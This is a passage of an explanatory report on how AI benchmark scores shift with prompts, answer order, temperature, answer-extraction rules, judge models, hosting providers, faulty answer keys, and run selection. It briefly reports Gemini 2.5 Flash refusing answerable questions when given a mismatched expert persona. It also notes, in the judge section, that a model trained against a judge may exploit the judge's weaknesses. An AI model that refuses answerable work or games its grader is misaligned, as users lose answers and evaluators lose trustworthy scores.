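Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused to answer in an average of 10.6 out of 25 tries when its persona was an expert in the wrong field, typically citing a lack of expertise. The one-sentence persona cost a reasoning model a large part of its score. It seems much easier to lower a current model's score with a bad prompt than to raise it with a clever one. When a developer compares its model with a rival's, readers therefore have more reason to worry that it prompted the rival's model badly than that it prompted its own cleverly.

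### Where the right answer sits

Option order can matter more than wording, especially if the right answer is always in the same place. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran 20 small open reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, usually 64 times per setting. They first put the correct answer at A for every question, then moved it to B, C or D, or to a random position. In the four models they examined most closely, A gave the best score, mostly by more than five points. Repeating the test with the same settings changed these models' scores by less than one point.

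Moving the correct answer changed scores by an average of 8.3 points for the ten models with 1.5 billion parameters and 4.0 points for the ten larger models, with 7 to 32 billion. Listing the options with their letters out of order, such as B, A, C, D, had an even bigger effect in most models, though ordinary exams don't do this.

A small tendency to choose the first option is enough to explain such gains. Suppose a model is unsure about 30% of the questions and picks A on 40% of those instead of 25%. This adds 4.5 percentage points to its score if the correct answer is always A, but nothing if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

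Zhu and colleagues report that some open-source harnesses put the correct answer at A by default. The consequences may be visible in their own figures for four models from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Model size | Score with the correct answer always at A | DeepSeek's published score | Difference | Effect of moving the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 40.3% | 33.8% | 6.5 | 8.6 |
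| 7 billion | 54.7% | 49.1% | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 61.3% | 59.1% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 32 billion | 67.4% | 62.1% | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The last two columns are close in every row, as one would expect if DeepSeek had shuffled the options, although other differences in set-up could also have contributed. Anyone who tested a new model with the correct answer always at A, and compared the result with DeepSeek's published score, would have seen an improvement of several points that had nothing to do with the model.

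The same mistake can affect studies of people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) kept the option order in its source data for GPQA Diamond, where the correct answer always came first. Participants chose the first option 38.2% of the time, so this was also their accuracy, and it is close to the 34% that skilled non-experts scored on the original test. On other tests with shuffled options, participants chose the first option 20.9% of the time. The study treats the difference as a sign of bias, but these figures can't separate a preference for the first option from knowledge of the answer.

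Zhu and colleagues also moved the instruction from after the question to before it, but only on the AIME mathematics contest. Scores changed by less than two points for the four DeepSeek models and by at most three for the rest. Putting the instruction last generally worked slightly better.

### Do newer models still care about order?

The most careful recent study uses law-school admission questions, not science questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 LSAT questions with three prompts: a minimal one, a detailed one with an expert persona, and one that allowed only a letter as the reply. Ku also shuffled the answer options. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with the three prompts, and shuffling lowered its score from 98.8% to 98.7%.

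Ku used an equivalence test, which suits the question better than an ordinary significance test, where "not significant" may only mean that the test was too small to detect an effect. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here two points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed every such comparison for both prompts and shuffling. But these models missed only one or two questions in a hundred, so there were few borderline questions on which a prompt or a shuffle could change the result. The finding may not hold on a test where they score 60%.

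One of Ku's small models was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Zhu and colleagues had tested. Shuffling the LSAT options turned 158 of its wrong answers right and 150 of its right answers wrong. The two studies are consistent because the LSAT already spreads its correct answers across the letters, so shuffling changes many answers without favouring gains or losses. Putting every correct answer at A, however, raises the score of a model that prefers A.

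Other studies of recent models are less reassuring:

- *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) shuffled questions with 20 options for two small open models. The answer changed on 17.8% of questions for Qwen3-8B and 11.0% for Gemma 4 12B. Rearranging only the options that the models considered hopeless changed 15.3% and 6.0%.
- *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from photographs, found that shuffling changed the overall scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models by no more than 1.4 points. On individual tasks the change reached 6.9 points, and 5.0 for Gemini.
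- *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that option order still swung the accuracy of models that read both text and images, and did so three to four times as much in open models as in Gemini.
- *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 4% to 6% on medical questions when the options changed places.

The last result conflicts with Ku's for the same two models. This may be because the medical questions were in the models' training data and recall depended partly on the questions' layout, but a second-hand figure isn't enough to tell. None of these studies tested a leading 2026 model on GPQA Diamond.

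### Temperature

To apply a temperature T, the software in effect raises the probability of each candidate token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Two candidates with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1 would have 69% and 31% at 0.5, and at 0 the model always picks the more likely one.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a test repeatable. In the Wharton experiment, GPT-4o's answers varied over 100 tries at temperature 0. Potatmitis and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 and found that repeated scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7. One likely cause is that servers handle many requests together and add up numbers in a different order each time. The tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and all the text after that token may then change.

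Low temperatures suit models that answer immediately more than models that reason first. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanics problems at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. As the temperature rose, most models scored lower when they answered without reasoning, but the smaller gpt-oss model scored higher when it reasoned. The scores of two Gemma 4 models hardly changed.

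A reasoning model at temperature 0 can get stuck repeating itself until it runs out of tokens. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this in a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-32B. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of looping replies from 28.8% to 18.0%, halved the share that ran out of tokens, and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The effect is probably smaller in uncompressed models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 knowledge questions with four recent open models, including gpt-oss-120B and Gemma 4 31B. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

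Evaluators cannot change the temperature of many leading models. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models accepted only a temperature of 1.0, and *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 offers no temperature control. Gemini 3 Pro, which did allow other settings, showed no detectable difference in performance on the first study's mental imagery tasks at 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0. The different default temperatures in the four GPQA harnesses therefore matter mainly for open models and older ones.

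### Picking the best prompt afterwards

Suppose a developer writes twenty sensible prompts that are equally good on average. Each one helps on some questions and hurts on others, as "Please" and "I order" did. On these 198 questions, one prompt will happen to help more often than it hurts. If the developer runs all twenty and reports the best result, the score goes up even though there is nothing improper about any single prompt.

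To estimate this gain, suppose a prompt typically shifts the chance of a right answer on each question by 10 points, up or down at random, which is roughly what GPT-4o's swings suggest. Over 198 questions, these shifts mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift in the overall score of 10/√198, or 0.7 points. The best of twenty such prompts will on average score 1.87 times that amount above the mean, a gain of 1.3 points, or between two and three questions.

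Running each prompt 100 times wouldn't remove this gain. Repetition averages out run-to-run noise, but this gain comes from a prompt happening to suit a fixed set of questions, which it does on every run. Only testing on more questions, or different ones, can expose that luck. The gain should also be smaller for a model that scores 95%, because changing the prompt would flip few of its answers between right and wrong.

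*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) chose a prompt and temperature for each model using 100 problems that were also part of its final test. As a check, it recalculated the results on the other 985 problems, and no score changed by more than 0.7 points. No prompt was best for every model, so using one prompt for all of them is not perfectly neutral either. GPQA Diamond is too small for a similar check to be precise.

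A careful search can also find prompts whose gains persist on new questions. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that had nothing to do with the task, such as ones about tone, ritual or an invented character. They chose the prompts on one set of questions and tested them on another. On GPQA, their best prompts raised Qwen3.5-27B's score to 54.4%, compared with 33.3% to 41.1% for seven standard prompts. The three smaller models in the study gained nothing over the best standard prompt.

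The gain for Qwen is too large to be selection bias, but the model may have started from an artificially low score. A Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters has scored 41.7% on graduate-level science without thinking, and with the standard prompts the 27-billion-parameter model scored just 47% to 83% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Perhaps the odd prompts got it to write out its reasoning or finish its answers properly. If so, they fixed a bad set-up, and a thinking budget might have fixed it too.

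### What current reasoning models still react to

No published result suggests that rewording a reasonable prompt raises a leading reasoning model's score on GPQA Diamond by more than about three points, and most suggest less than one. Temperature matters even less, provided the evaluator uses the developer's default. Always putting the right answer in the same position can still distort the scores of small open models, and there is no reason to do it with any model, since shuffling the options takes almost no effort. Instructions that stop a model from thinking or give it a reason to refuse can still lower its score by many points.

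These results may not apply to tests in which a model works through a long task on a computer, such as Terminal-Bench-Science. In those tests, the prompt is part of a larger program that also gives the model its tools. Epoch AI reports that switching this program alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

An equivalence test like Ku's, on science questions that current models still often get wrong, would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. GPQA Diamond is barely large enough for this. The 10-point shifts above imply that two prompts typically differ by 14 points on a single question. On GPQA Diamond, the difference between their average scores would then have a standard error of one point, however many times the tester repeats the runs. The measured gap would have to be under 0.4 points to rule out a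 true difference of two points. With 1,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a gap of up to 1.3 points would be small enough.

Testing four prompts with four runs each would take 16,000 answers per model, or about $1,600 at the ten cents per question that GPT-5.6 Sol costs on GPQA Diamond. If the tester moved the correct answer to a different position on each run, the same answers would show whether the model favours certain positions and whether any prompt was better than the rest.

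## How much of the score comes from extracting and marking the answer?

Even on a four-option exam, the score can depend on the rule used to find a model's answer in its reply and compare it with the key. A strict and a lenient rule applied to the same replies from a leading model of 2026 have given scores more than three points apart. Free-response exams such as Humanity's Last Exam rely on a second model to judge answers, and some questions on both kinds of exam have wrong keys.

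### Three ways to read an answer

In the oldest method, the model doesn't write a reply, and the harness picks whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the first token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. The model might have started its reply with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", in which case the probabilities of the four letters are weak evidence of its choice. Or a letter may be probable for grammatical reasons, like the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

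Most GPQA harnesses let the model write a full reply and then search it for a fixed pattern, such as "ANSWER:" followed by a letter. Some try several patterns in turn. In *ABCD* (2026), which used the ten-option exam MMLU-Pro, the first pattern found the answer in over 95% of replies from most models but in only 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models. MMLU-Pro's own code falls back on a standalone capital letter between A and J, so it could mistake the word "I" for an answer.

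In the third method, the evaluator gives a second model the reply and the answer key and asks whether they match. To see how the methods differ, suppose an evaluator shuffles the options in GPQA's energy question so that 10⁻⁴ eV is option C. A model replies: "A state that lasts 10⁻⁹ seconds has an energy spread of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV, so only 10⁻⁴ eV is large enough. The answer is (C)."

| Scorer | What it finds | Mark |
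|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Probably A, because the reply starts with the word "A" | Wrong |
| Strict pattern: "ANSWER:" and a letter | Nothing | Wrong |
| Lenient pattern: "answer is" and a letter, with or without brackets | C | Right |
| Second model with the key | C | Right |

Scoring by probabilities is a poor choice for reasoning models because it skips the reasoning. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a related method that compares the probabilities of the options' full text. On competition mathematics problems, the method's agreement with the truth was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

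### Scores below random guessing

Under Epoch AI's strict scorer, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, the same as Yi-34B-Chat, and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%. Random guessing would score about 25%. If these models did at least that well on their readable replies, then at least 40% of replies were unreadable for the two models that scored 15%, and at least 48% for open-mistral-7b.

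*ABCD* picks a random answer when no pattern matches. On GPQA, that would raise a model's score from 15% back to 25% if it had the minimum 40% of unreadable replies. A model with 2% of unreadable replies would gain only half a percentage point, but that would still be credit for replies with no readable answer.

Strong models lose less, but they can still lose some points. Nordfors (2026), in *The Metanym Game*, rescored the same GPQA Diamond replies under a stricter rule, and three models lost between 1.5 and 3.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 77.3%, a difference of seven questions. This 3.5-point drop is larger than the gap between the first and last models in OpenAI's September launch table.

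The effect is larger when the reply contains no letter at all. *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025) took six small open models' free-form reasoning about GPQA Diamond questions and matched it to the answer options, first with a rule that picked the option sharing the most wording with the reply, then with a second model, Phi-4. Scores with Phi-4 ranged from 1 point lower to 17 points higher than with the rule. Some of that gain may come from Phi-4's own knowledge of science, because a model matching a vague reply to an option can favour its own answer.

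Rule-based graders do worst on open-ended answers. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested a rule-based checker on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had marked correct, and the checker accepted only 22.2% of them. Rejections were most common for lists and text. Because the sample included only answers Gemini had accepted, it doesn't measure how often Gemini accepted wrong ones.

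### How a lenient scorer inflates a score

Lenient scoring recovers these lost points but can also inflate the score. Suppose a model is unsure about 20% of the questions and ends those replies with two letters, such as "A or C". If one of the two is right 80% of the time, a pattern that accepts the right letter anywhere in the last line adds 16 percentage points to the total score. If the model had to choose one letter, these questions would add about 8.

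Retrying only the questions marked wrong also raises the score, because the evaluator is using the answer key to choose which questions get a second attempt. A model that scores 90% and has a 30% chance of getting each retried question right ends up with 93% on average. Retrying crashed requests is harmless by comparison, as long as the evaluator does it without looking at the marks.

Re-marking only the failed replies creates a similar bias. In *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), a rule extracted and marked each answer, and Llama-3 70B then reread the replies marked wrong. The study notes that this second step can only raise a score. It found only a handful of wrong replies that got credit, but the original rule had passed some of them, so Llama never reread those. For instance, if the correct answer is 2, a rule may find it in "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls" and give credit. An evaluator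 can avoid the bias by giving every reply to the second marker.

Missing answers inflate a score if the evaluator leaves them out, as do replies cut off by a token limit. Suppose a model gets 172 of the 198 Diamond questions right and returns nothing for 12 because of timeouts. Its score is 86.9% if the missing answers count as wrong, but 92.5% if the evaluator counts only the 186 questions it answered.

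| What the evaluator does with the 12 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as wrong | 172/198 | 86.9% |
| Runs them again, and the model gets 6 right | 178/198 | 89.9% |
| Leaves them out | 172/186 | 92.5% |

To earn 92.5% on the full test, the model would need to get 11 of the 12 missing questions right.

According to Epoch AI, the scores OpenAI published for o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, covered only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with OpenAI's infrastructure. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 would be between 66.8% and 71.4%. The omitted problems weren't necessarily the hardest, so the true figure may well be close to 70%, but they account for 4.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many rival models.

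### A judge that accepts near misses

A second model that marks answers makes two kinds of mistake. If a is the model's true accuracy, m is the share of right answers the judge rejects, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts, then:

measured score = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic markers, cites a judge that had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on a set of mathematics problems. With those error rates, a model whose true accuracy is 40% would score 54%, and one whose true accuracy is 90% would score 79%. This halves the gap between the two models and lowers the stronger one's score, so a lenient judge doesn't necessarily help the developer of the best model.

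The review finds that judges mostly lean towards accepting answers, though there are exceptions, such as one marking model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Some judges are also easy to fool. Llama-3-70B had an average false-positive rate of 80.6% on replies that were just a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, compared with 6.0% for o1. Ordinary exam replies don't look like that, but a model trained to score well with a judge may produce replies that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

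A model marks answers much better when it has the answer key. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 mark competition mathematics with and without the key. On their agreement scale, it scored 0.72 when it had to decide for itself whether a solution was correct and 0.98 when it only had to compare the answer with the key. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 at the comparison.

Judges for Humanity's Last Exam have the answer key, but marking most questions still takes some judgement. According to Scale Labs, only 24% of the questions are multiple choice, which leaves about 1,900 of the 2,500 that need it. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, uses o3-mini as the judge and warns that another judge or prompt could give slightly different results on edge cases such as acceptable precision. For example, judges could reasonably disagree on whether to accept "about 7" when the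 key is 6.6.

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports a check of a DeepSeek judge's marks on 127 free-response answers from the exam. One author set aside three answers as too ambiguous and agreed with the judge on 120 of the other 124. Four disagreements in 124 are consistent with a true disagreement rate between about 1% and 8%. A 3% rate would move a score by three points if the disagreements all raised it or all lowered it, and by less if they did some of each.

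That is one judge and one person, who can't have been a specialist in every subject. Studies in which several judges mark the same replies to this exam are hard to find. The issue also matters for the exam's successor, HLE-Diamond, because Artificial Analysis marks all 1,000 of its questions with an "equality checker" model and runs each question once.

### GPQA without the options

Chandak and colleagues also removed the four options from GPQA Diamond and had models write their own answers. Many questions make no sense without the options ("Which of the following...") or have several good answers, so human reviewers kept only the 126 that were specific enough. People then marked replies from four leading models by comparing them with the answer key. Small recent models did this comparison almost as consistently as people. Frontier models marking without the key did worse, and over 80% of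 their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

Accuracy on those 126 questions fell by more than 20% across the models, all from 2025 or earlier, and the best scored 60%. Losing lucky guesses explains only part of this. By the guessing formula, a model that scores 80% with four options would score 73% without lucky guesses. The rest of the drop probably comes from losing the other help that options give. Chandak and colleagues saw models work out an answer, detect a mistake because it matched none of the options, and try again.

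The options alone can reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it scored 34% on SuperGPQA, compared with 10% for random guessing. GPQA's writers took explicit measures against such shortcuts.

Some rankings also changed without the answer options. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, for example, dropped sharply on GPQA Diamond. People who type a chemistry question into a chatbot rarely supply four candidate answers, so a normal GPQA score overstates how often they will get a correct reply. This doesn't make the score inflated, because everyone runs the test with options and readers know it.

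### The same model from different companies

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can host it and sell access. Epoch AI tested whether the host matters. It ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA Diamond through many hosts, with four runs each and the other settings fixed. It retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. Scores differed between hosts for every model, for several reasons:

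- Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, above all for GLM-4.6.
- Some returned empty or truncated replies although the model hadn't reached its token limit.
- Some cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to do the test properly, and Epoch AI dropped hosts whose stated limits were too low.
- A few replies ran past the ten-minute timeout, and a few repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

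If 8% of requests fail in these ways and the model gets 80% of the rest right, its score is 73.6%. An evaluator who reads the logs will notice the empty replies, but a lost setting is harder to catch because the replies look normal. Epoch AI sent its requests for gpt-oss to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many hosts. The reasoning-effort setting got lost, so the model performed the same whether Epoch AI requested low, medium or high effort.

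Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports a similar fault at Microsoft's Azure in August 2025, when its servers ran old software that ignored the effort setting and used medium for every request. On the AIME mathematics contest, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.0% on Azure before Microsoft fixed the fault and 93.3% afterward, matching the best hosts. On GPQA Diamond, Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, relays a gap of 6.3 points, or about 12 questions, between Amazon Bedrock and the leading host over 16 runs.

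According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis now checks hosts against its own copy of each model, partly on 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, each repeated ten times. On its page for gpt-oss-120b, hosts range from 70% (Cloudflare) to 101% (Amazon Bedrock), which appear to be percentages of the reference accuracy. The index also covers tool use and long documents, so these figures don't translate directly into points on a science exam.

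Nearly all these faults lower scores, so a developer gains nothing from them in its own results, but it can benefit from them when it tests a rival. If it runs its own model on its own servers and a rival's open model through a faulty host, its lead grows by several points, even if no one intends it. The risk is highest just after a release, when developers most want a comparison. Epoch AI found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. It normally reruns requests for its public benchmarking site until no errors remain.

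### Wrong answers in the GPQA Diamond key

An exam key can be wrong, or a question can have no single right answer. In a post on an NYU website, David Rein, GPQA's lead author, estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions are sound. The lower figure is the experts' corrected score on the whole pool of questions, and the upper figure holds only if Diamond's filter removed every flawed question. Some flawed questions will have passed the filter, because an expert can pick the intended option for a bad reason. Rein guessed that there were few, but he had no measurement.

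Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of Diamond questions may be invalid and at least 90% are valid, according to labindex.pages.dev. A model that knew every valid answer and guessed on the 16 questions that make up that 8% would get four of them right by luck and score 93.9%.

The top models have passed that mark. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, which means it misses about seven questions. If 16 questions are invalid, its answers must match the key on at least nine of them, and random guessing would do that less than 1% of the time.

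Flawed questions can have predictable answers, though. Rein describes a quantum computing question that misused a technical term and contained a wrong coefficient. One expert could still find the intended option by ruling out choices that broke basic mathematical conditions. Rein concludes that once models pass the ceiling set by the flaws, further gains increasingly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes. Those gains could also reflect memorization, since the questions and answers have been public since 2023.

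A two-point lead at the top of the table amounts to four questions, and all four could be flawed, so the lead doesn't show that the higher-scoring model is better at science.

Bad questions are hard to remove without biasing the scores. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an anonymous summary that is weak evidence, reports that an audit of GPQA and two other tests found up to 12% of questions faulty, and that top models scored around 98% on the cleaned versions. But if an auditor starts with the questions that models get wrong, deleting some of them will raise the scores even when the questions were fine.

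### A quarter of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, a filter that raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions had a wrong key and the models could answer 80% of the rest. Nearly all the faulty questions would pass the filter, but only a fifth of the others would, so about 21% of the finished exam would be faulty. Reviewers could have caught these errors, but The Decoder reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. The research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that were misleading or conflicted with published literature.

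In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions for the Chinese company Alibaba. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation accompanying the answer, which doesn't affect scores. The researchers then tested models on the text questions before and after the corrections, with five runs each. The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer key they had changed.

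| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Gemini gained about 8 points on the whole test and 30 on the changed questions, so the changed questions must make up roughly a quarter of the test. The figures for the other models are similar. The models' ranking stayed the same, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from seven points to five.

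The corrections may favour models slightly. Zhai and colleagues used answers from several leading models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. They were therefore less likely to notice a question if the models' answers and the key were both wrong. Still, the wrong keys had clearly lowered scores, and a developer that compares its score on a corrected version with a rival's score on the original would gain eight points or more from the change of test.

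### Marking saved replies again

Measuring scorer effects takes little work because nobody needs to generate new answers. Epoch AI publishes the full replies from its GPQA Diamond runs, along with how it scored each one. Sixteen runs give 3,168 replies per model. An outsider could mark them all with a strict pattern, a lenient pattern and a second model that has the answer key, then read only the replies on which the three disagree. If they disagreed on 2%, the outsider would read about 63 replies per model. If the strict and lenient scores differed by less than half a point (about one question), the choice of scorer would hardly matter for current models on this test.

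For Humanity's Last Exam, three judge models from different developers could mark the same replies. Specialists would then have to check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, as well as the cases where they differ, because judges that share a bias towards accepting nearly correct answers will agree in marking them correct.

Finding the ceiling on GPQA Diamond requires human experts, who could solve the 20 or so questions that top models most often miss, mixed with 20 that the models always get right, without seeing the answer key. The second group would show whether flaws are common throughout the test or only where models fail. GPQA paid experts almost $100 an hour, so having three experts spend an hour on each question would cost about $12,000.

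## Do developers' scores hold up when others repeat the test?

Independent testers who rerun GPQA Diamond usually get within two or three points of the developer's published score, though a few gaps have been much larger. A small gap is a sign of inflation only if chance is unlikely to explain it, and the usual standard error is the wrong measure of how much scores vary by chance.

### Two kinds of chance error

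For a model that scores 85% on one pass through 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or 2.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this error into two parts. The first comes from the choice of questions: GPQA's writers could have produced 198 other questions of the same kind, and the model would have found some sets easier than others. The second is run-to-run noise. If x is the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, n is the number of questions and K is the number of times the model answers each one, then:

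(standard error)² = [variance of x across questions + (average of x(1 − x)) / K] / n

Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty caused by random variation between runs. For example, a hypothetical model might always get 70% of the questions right, have a 70% chance on each of another 20%, and have a 10% chance on each of the rest. Its average score would be 85%.

| Runs | Error from run-to-run noise | Error from the choice of questions | Total standard error |
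|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Averaging sixteen runs nearly eliminates the noise between runs but lowers the total standard error by only half a point. Treating the 3,168 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.6 points, which is too small for a claim about how well the model answers questions of this kind and too large for a claim about these 198 questions alone.

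*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, compares error bars for several models on GPQA Diamond. The usual error bars are far too wide for benchmark accuracy, and two models can differ significantly on the 198 questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

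Someone who repeats a developer's test uses the same 198 questions, so chance in the selection of questions affects both scores equally. The two scores can differ only because of random variation between runs or differences in set-up.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise. Suppose a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 it gives its likelier answer every time, so its chance on each question becomes either 0 or 100%, and the variance of those chances across questions triples. A single run is no more precise than before, and extra runs no longer improve precision.

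### Comparing two models question by question

When two models take the same test, an evaluator can compare their results on each question, not just their totals. Suppose model A gets 178 questions right and model B gets 170, a gap of four percentage points. From the totals alone, the standard error of the gap is 3.3 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the models disagree on just 12 questions, with A right on ten and B on two. The standard error falls to 1.7 points, and two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided only about 4% of the time. If they disagreed on 40 questions, 24 to 16, the standard error would be 3.2 points and pairing would offer almost no advantage.

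Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made paired comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap between two models was usually about the same as that of one model's score. For a model scoring 95% on GPQA Diamond, that is 1.5 points, so a gap has to reach about three points to be statistically significant. The highest and lowest scores among the five models in OpenAI's September launch table are 2.3 points apart. If each score came from a single run, the table doesn't establish that any of the five models is better than another.

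Wang also found that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part of the error in paired comparisons, which makes averaging over repeated runs worthwhile. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points before an ordinary comparison of single runs is significant. Pairing or averaging alone cuts this to 8 points, and using both cuts it to between 2 and 4.

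Miller works through a similar case with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. The smallest gap that a paired test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. The paper makes a small error in accounting for the overlap between the models, and the corrected figures are about 12.9 and 6.8. Both pairs of figures assume that the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Leading models are almost certain to answer most questions correctly, so the test should be able to detect smaller gaps between them.

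A paired test requires a list of which questions each model got right, and developers rarely publish one. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had no such list when reanalysing Meta's comparison of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. A paired test might have confirmed some of them, but similar gaps would be harder to confirm on GPQA Diamond, because MMLU has 71 times as many questions.

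### Publishing the best run

A developer could run a test several times and publish the highest score. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of five will be on average 1.2 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of 16 will be 1.8 standard deviations above.

Zhu and colleagues published enough data to check this. They ran DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond 64 times, with the correct answer always at A. The scores averaged 40.3% and ranged from 34.3% to 48.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The last column below shows the average of the best scores from each group when the runs are divided, in the order listed, into groups of five or 16.

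| Runs to choose from | Best score predicted by the bell curve | Best score in the actual runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 43.9% | 44.5% |
| 16 | 45.7% | 46.5% |
| 64 | 47.5% | 48.0% |

Picking the best of 16 runs would have added about six points to this model's score without any change to the model, the prompt or the scorer. It could also have put the 7-billion-parameter version, whose best run scored 63.6%, ahead of the 14-billion-parameter version, which averaged 61.3%.

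Larger models' scores vary less between runs. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 67.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Its best run scored 75.8%, which a bell curve would rarely produce in 64 runs. The second best scored 72.7%, about what the curve predicts for the best run. For a model that scores 95%, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed 1.5 points, so publishing the best of five runs would add at most 1.8 points on average, which is still most of the gap between the first and last models in OpenAI's table.

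A developer can also unintentionally fail to average out the noise by using the same random seed for every run. Zhu and colleagues chose 16 seeds, ran the test 16 times with each, and averaged the scores for each seed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's averages ranged from 36.1% to 46.0%, whereas 16 independent averages would typically have spanned less than three points. With a fixed seed, this model's score stopped changing after one or two runs, so most of the later runs were copies. A reported "average of 16 runs" is therefore reassuring only if the runs used different seeds.

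Zhu and colleagues also estimated how many independent runs would bring the average within one point of the true value with 90% confidence. The two smaller models needed 26 and 28 runs on GPQA Diamond, and the two larger ones needed 14.

### Claimed gains that disappeared

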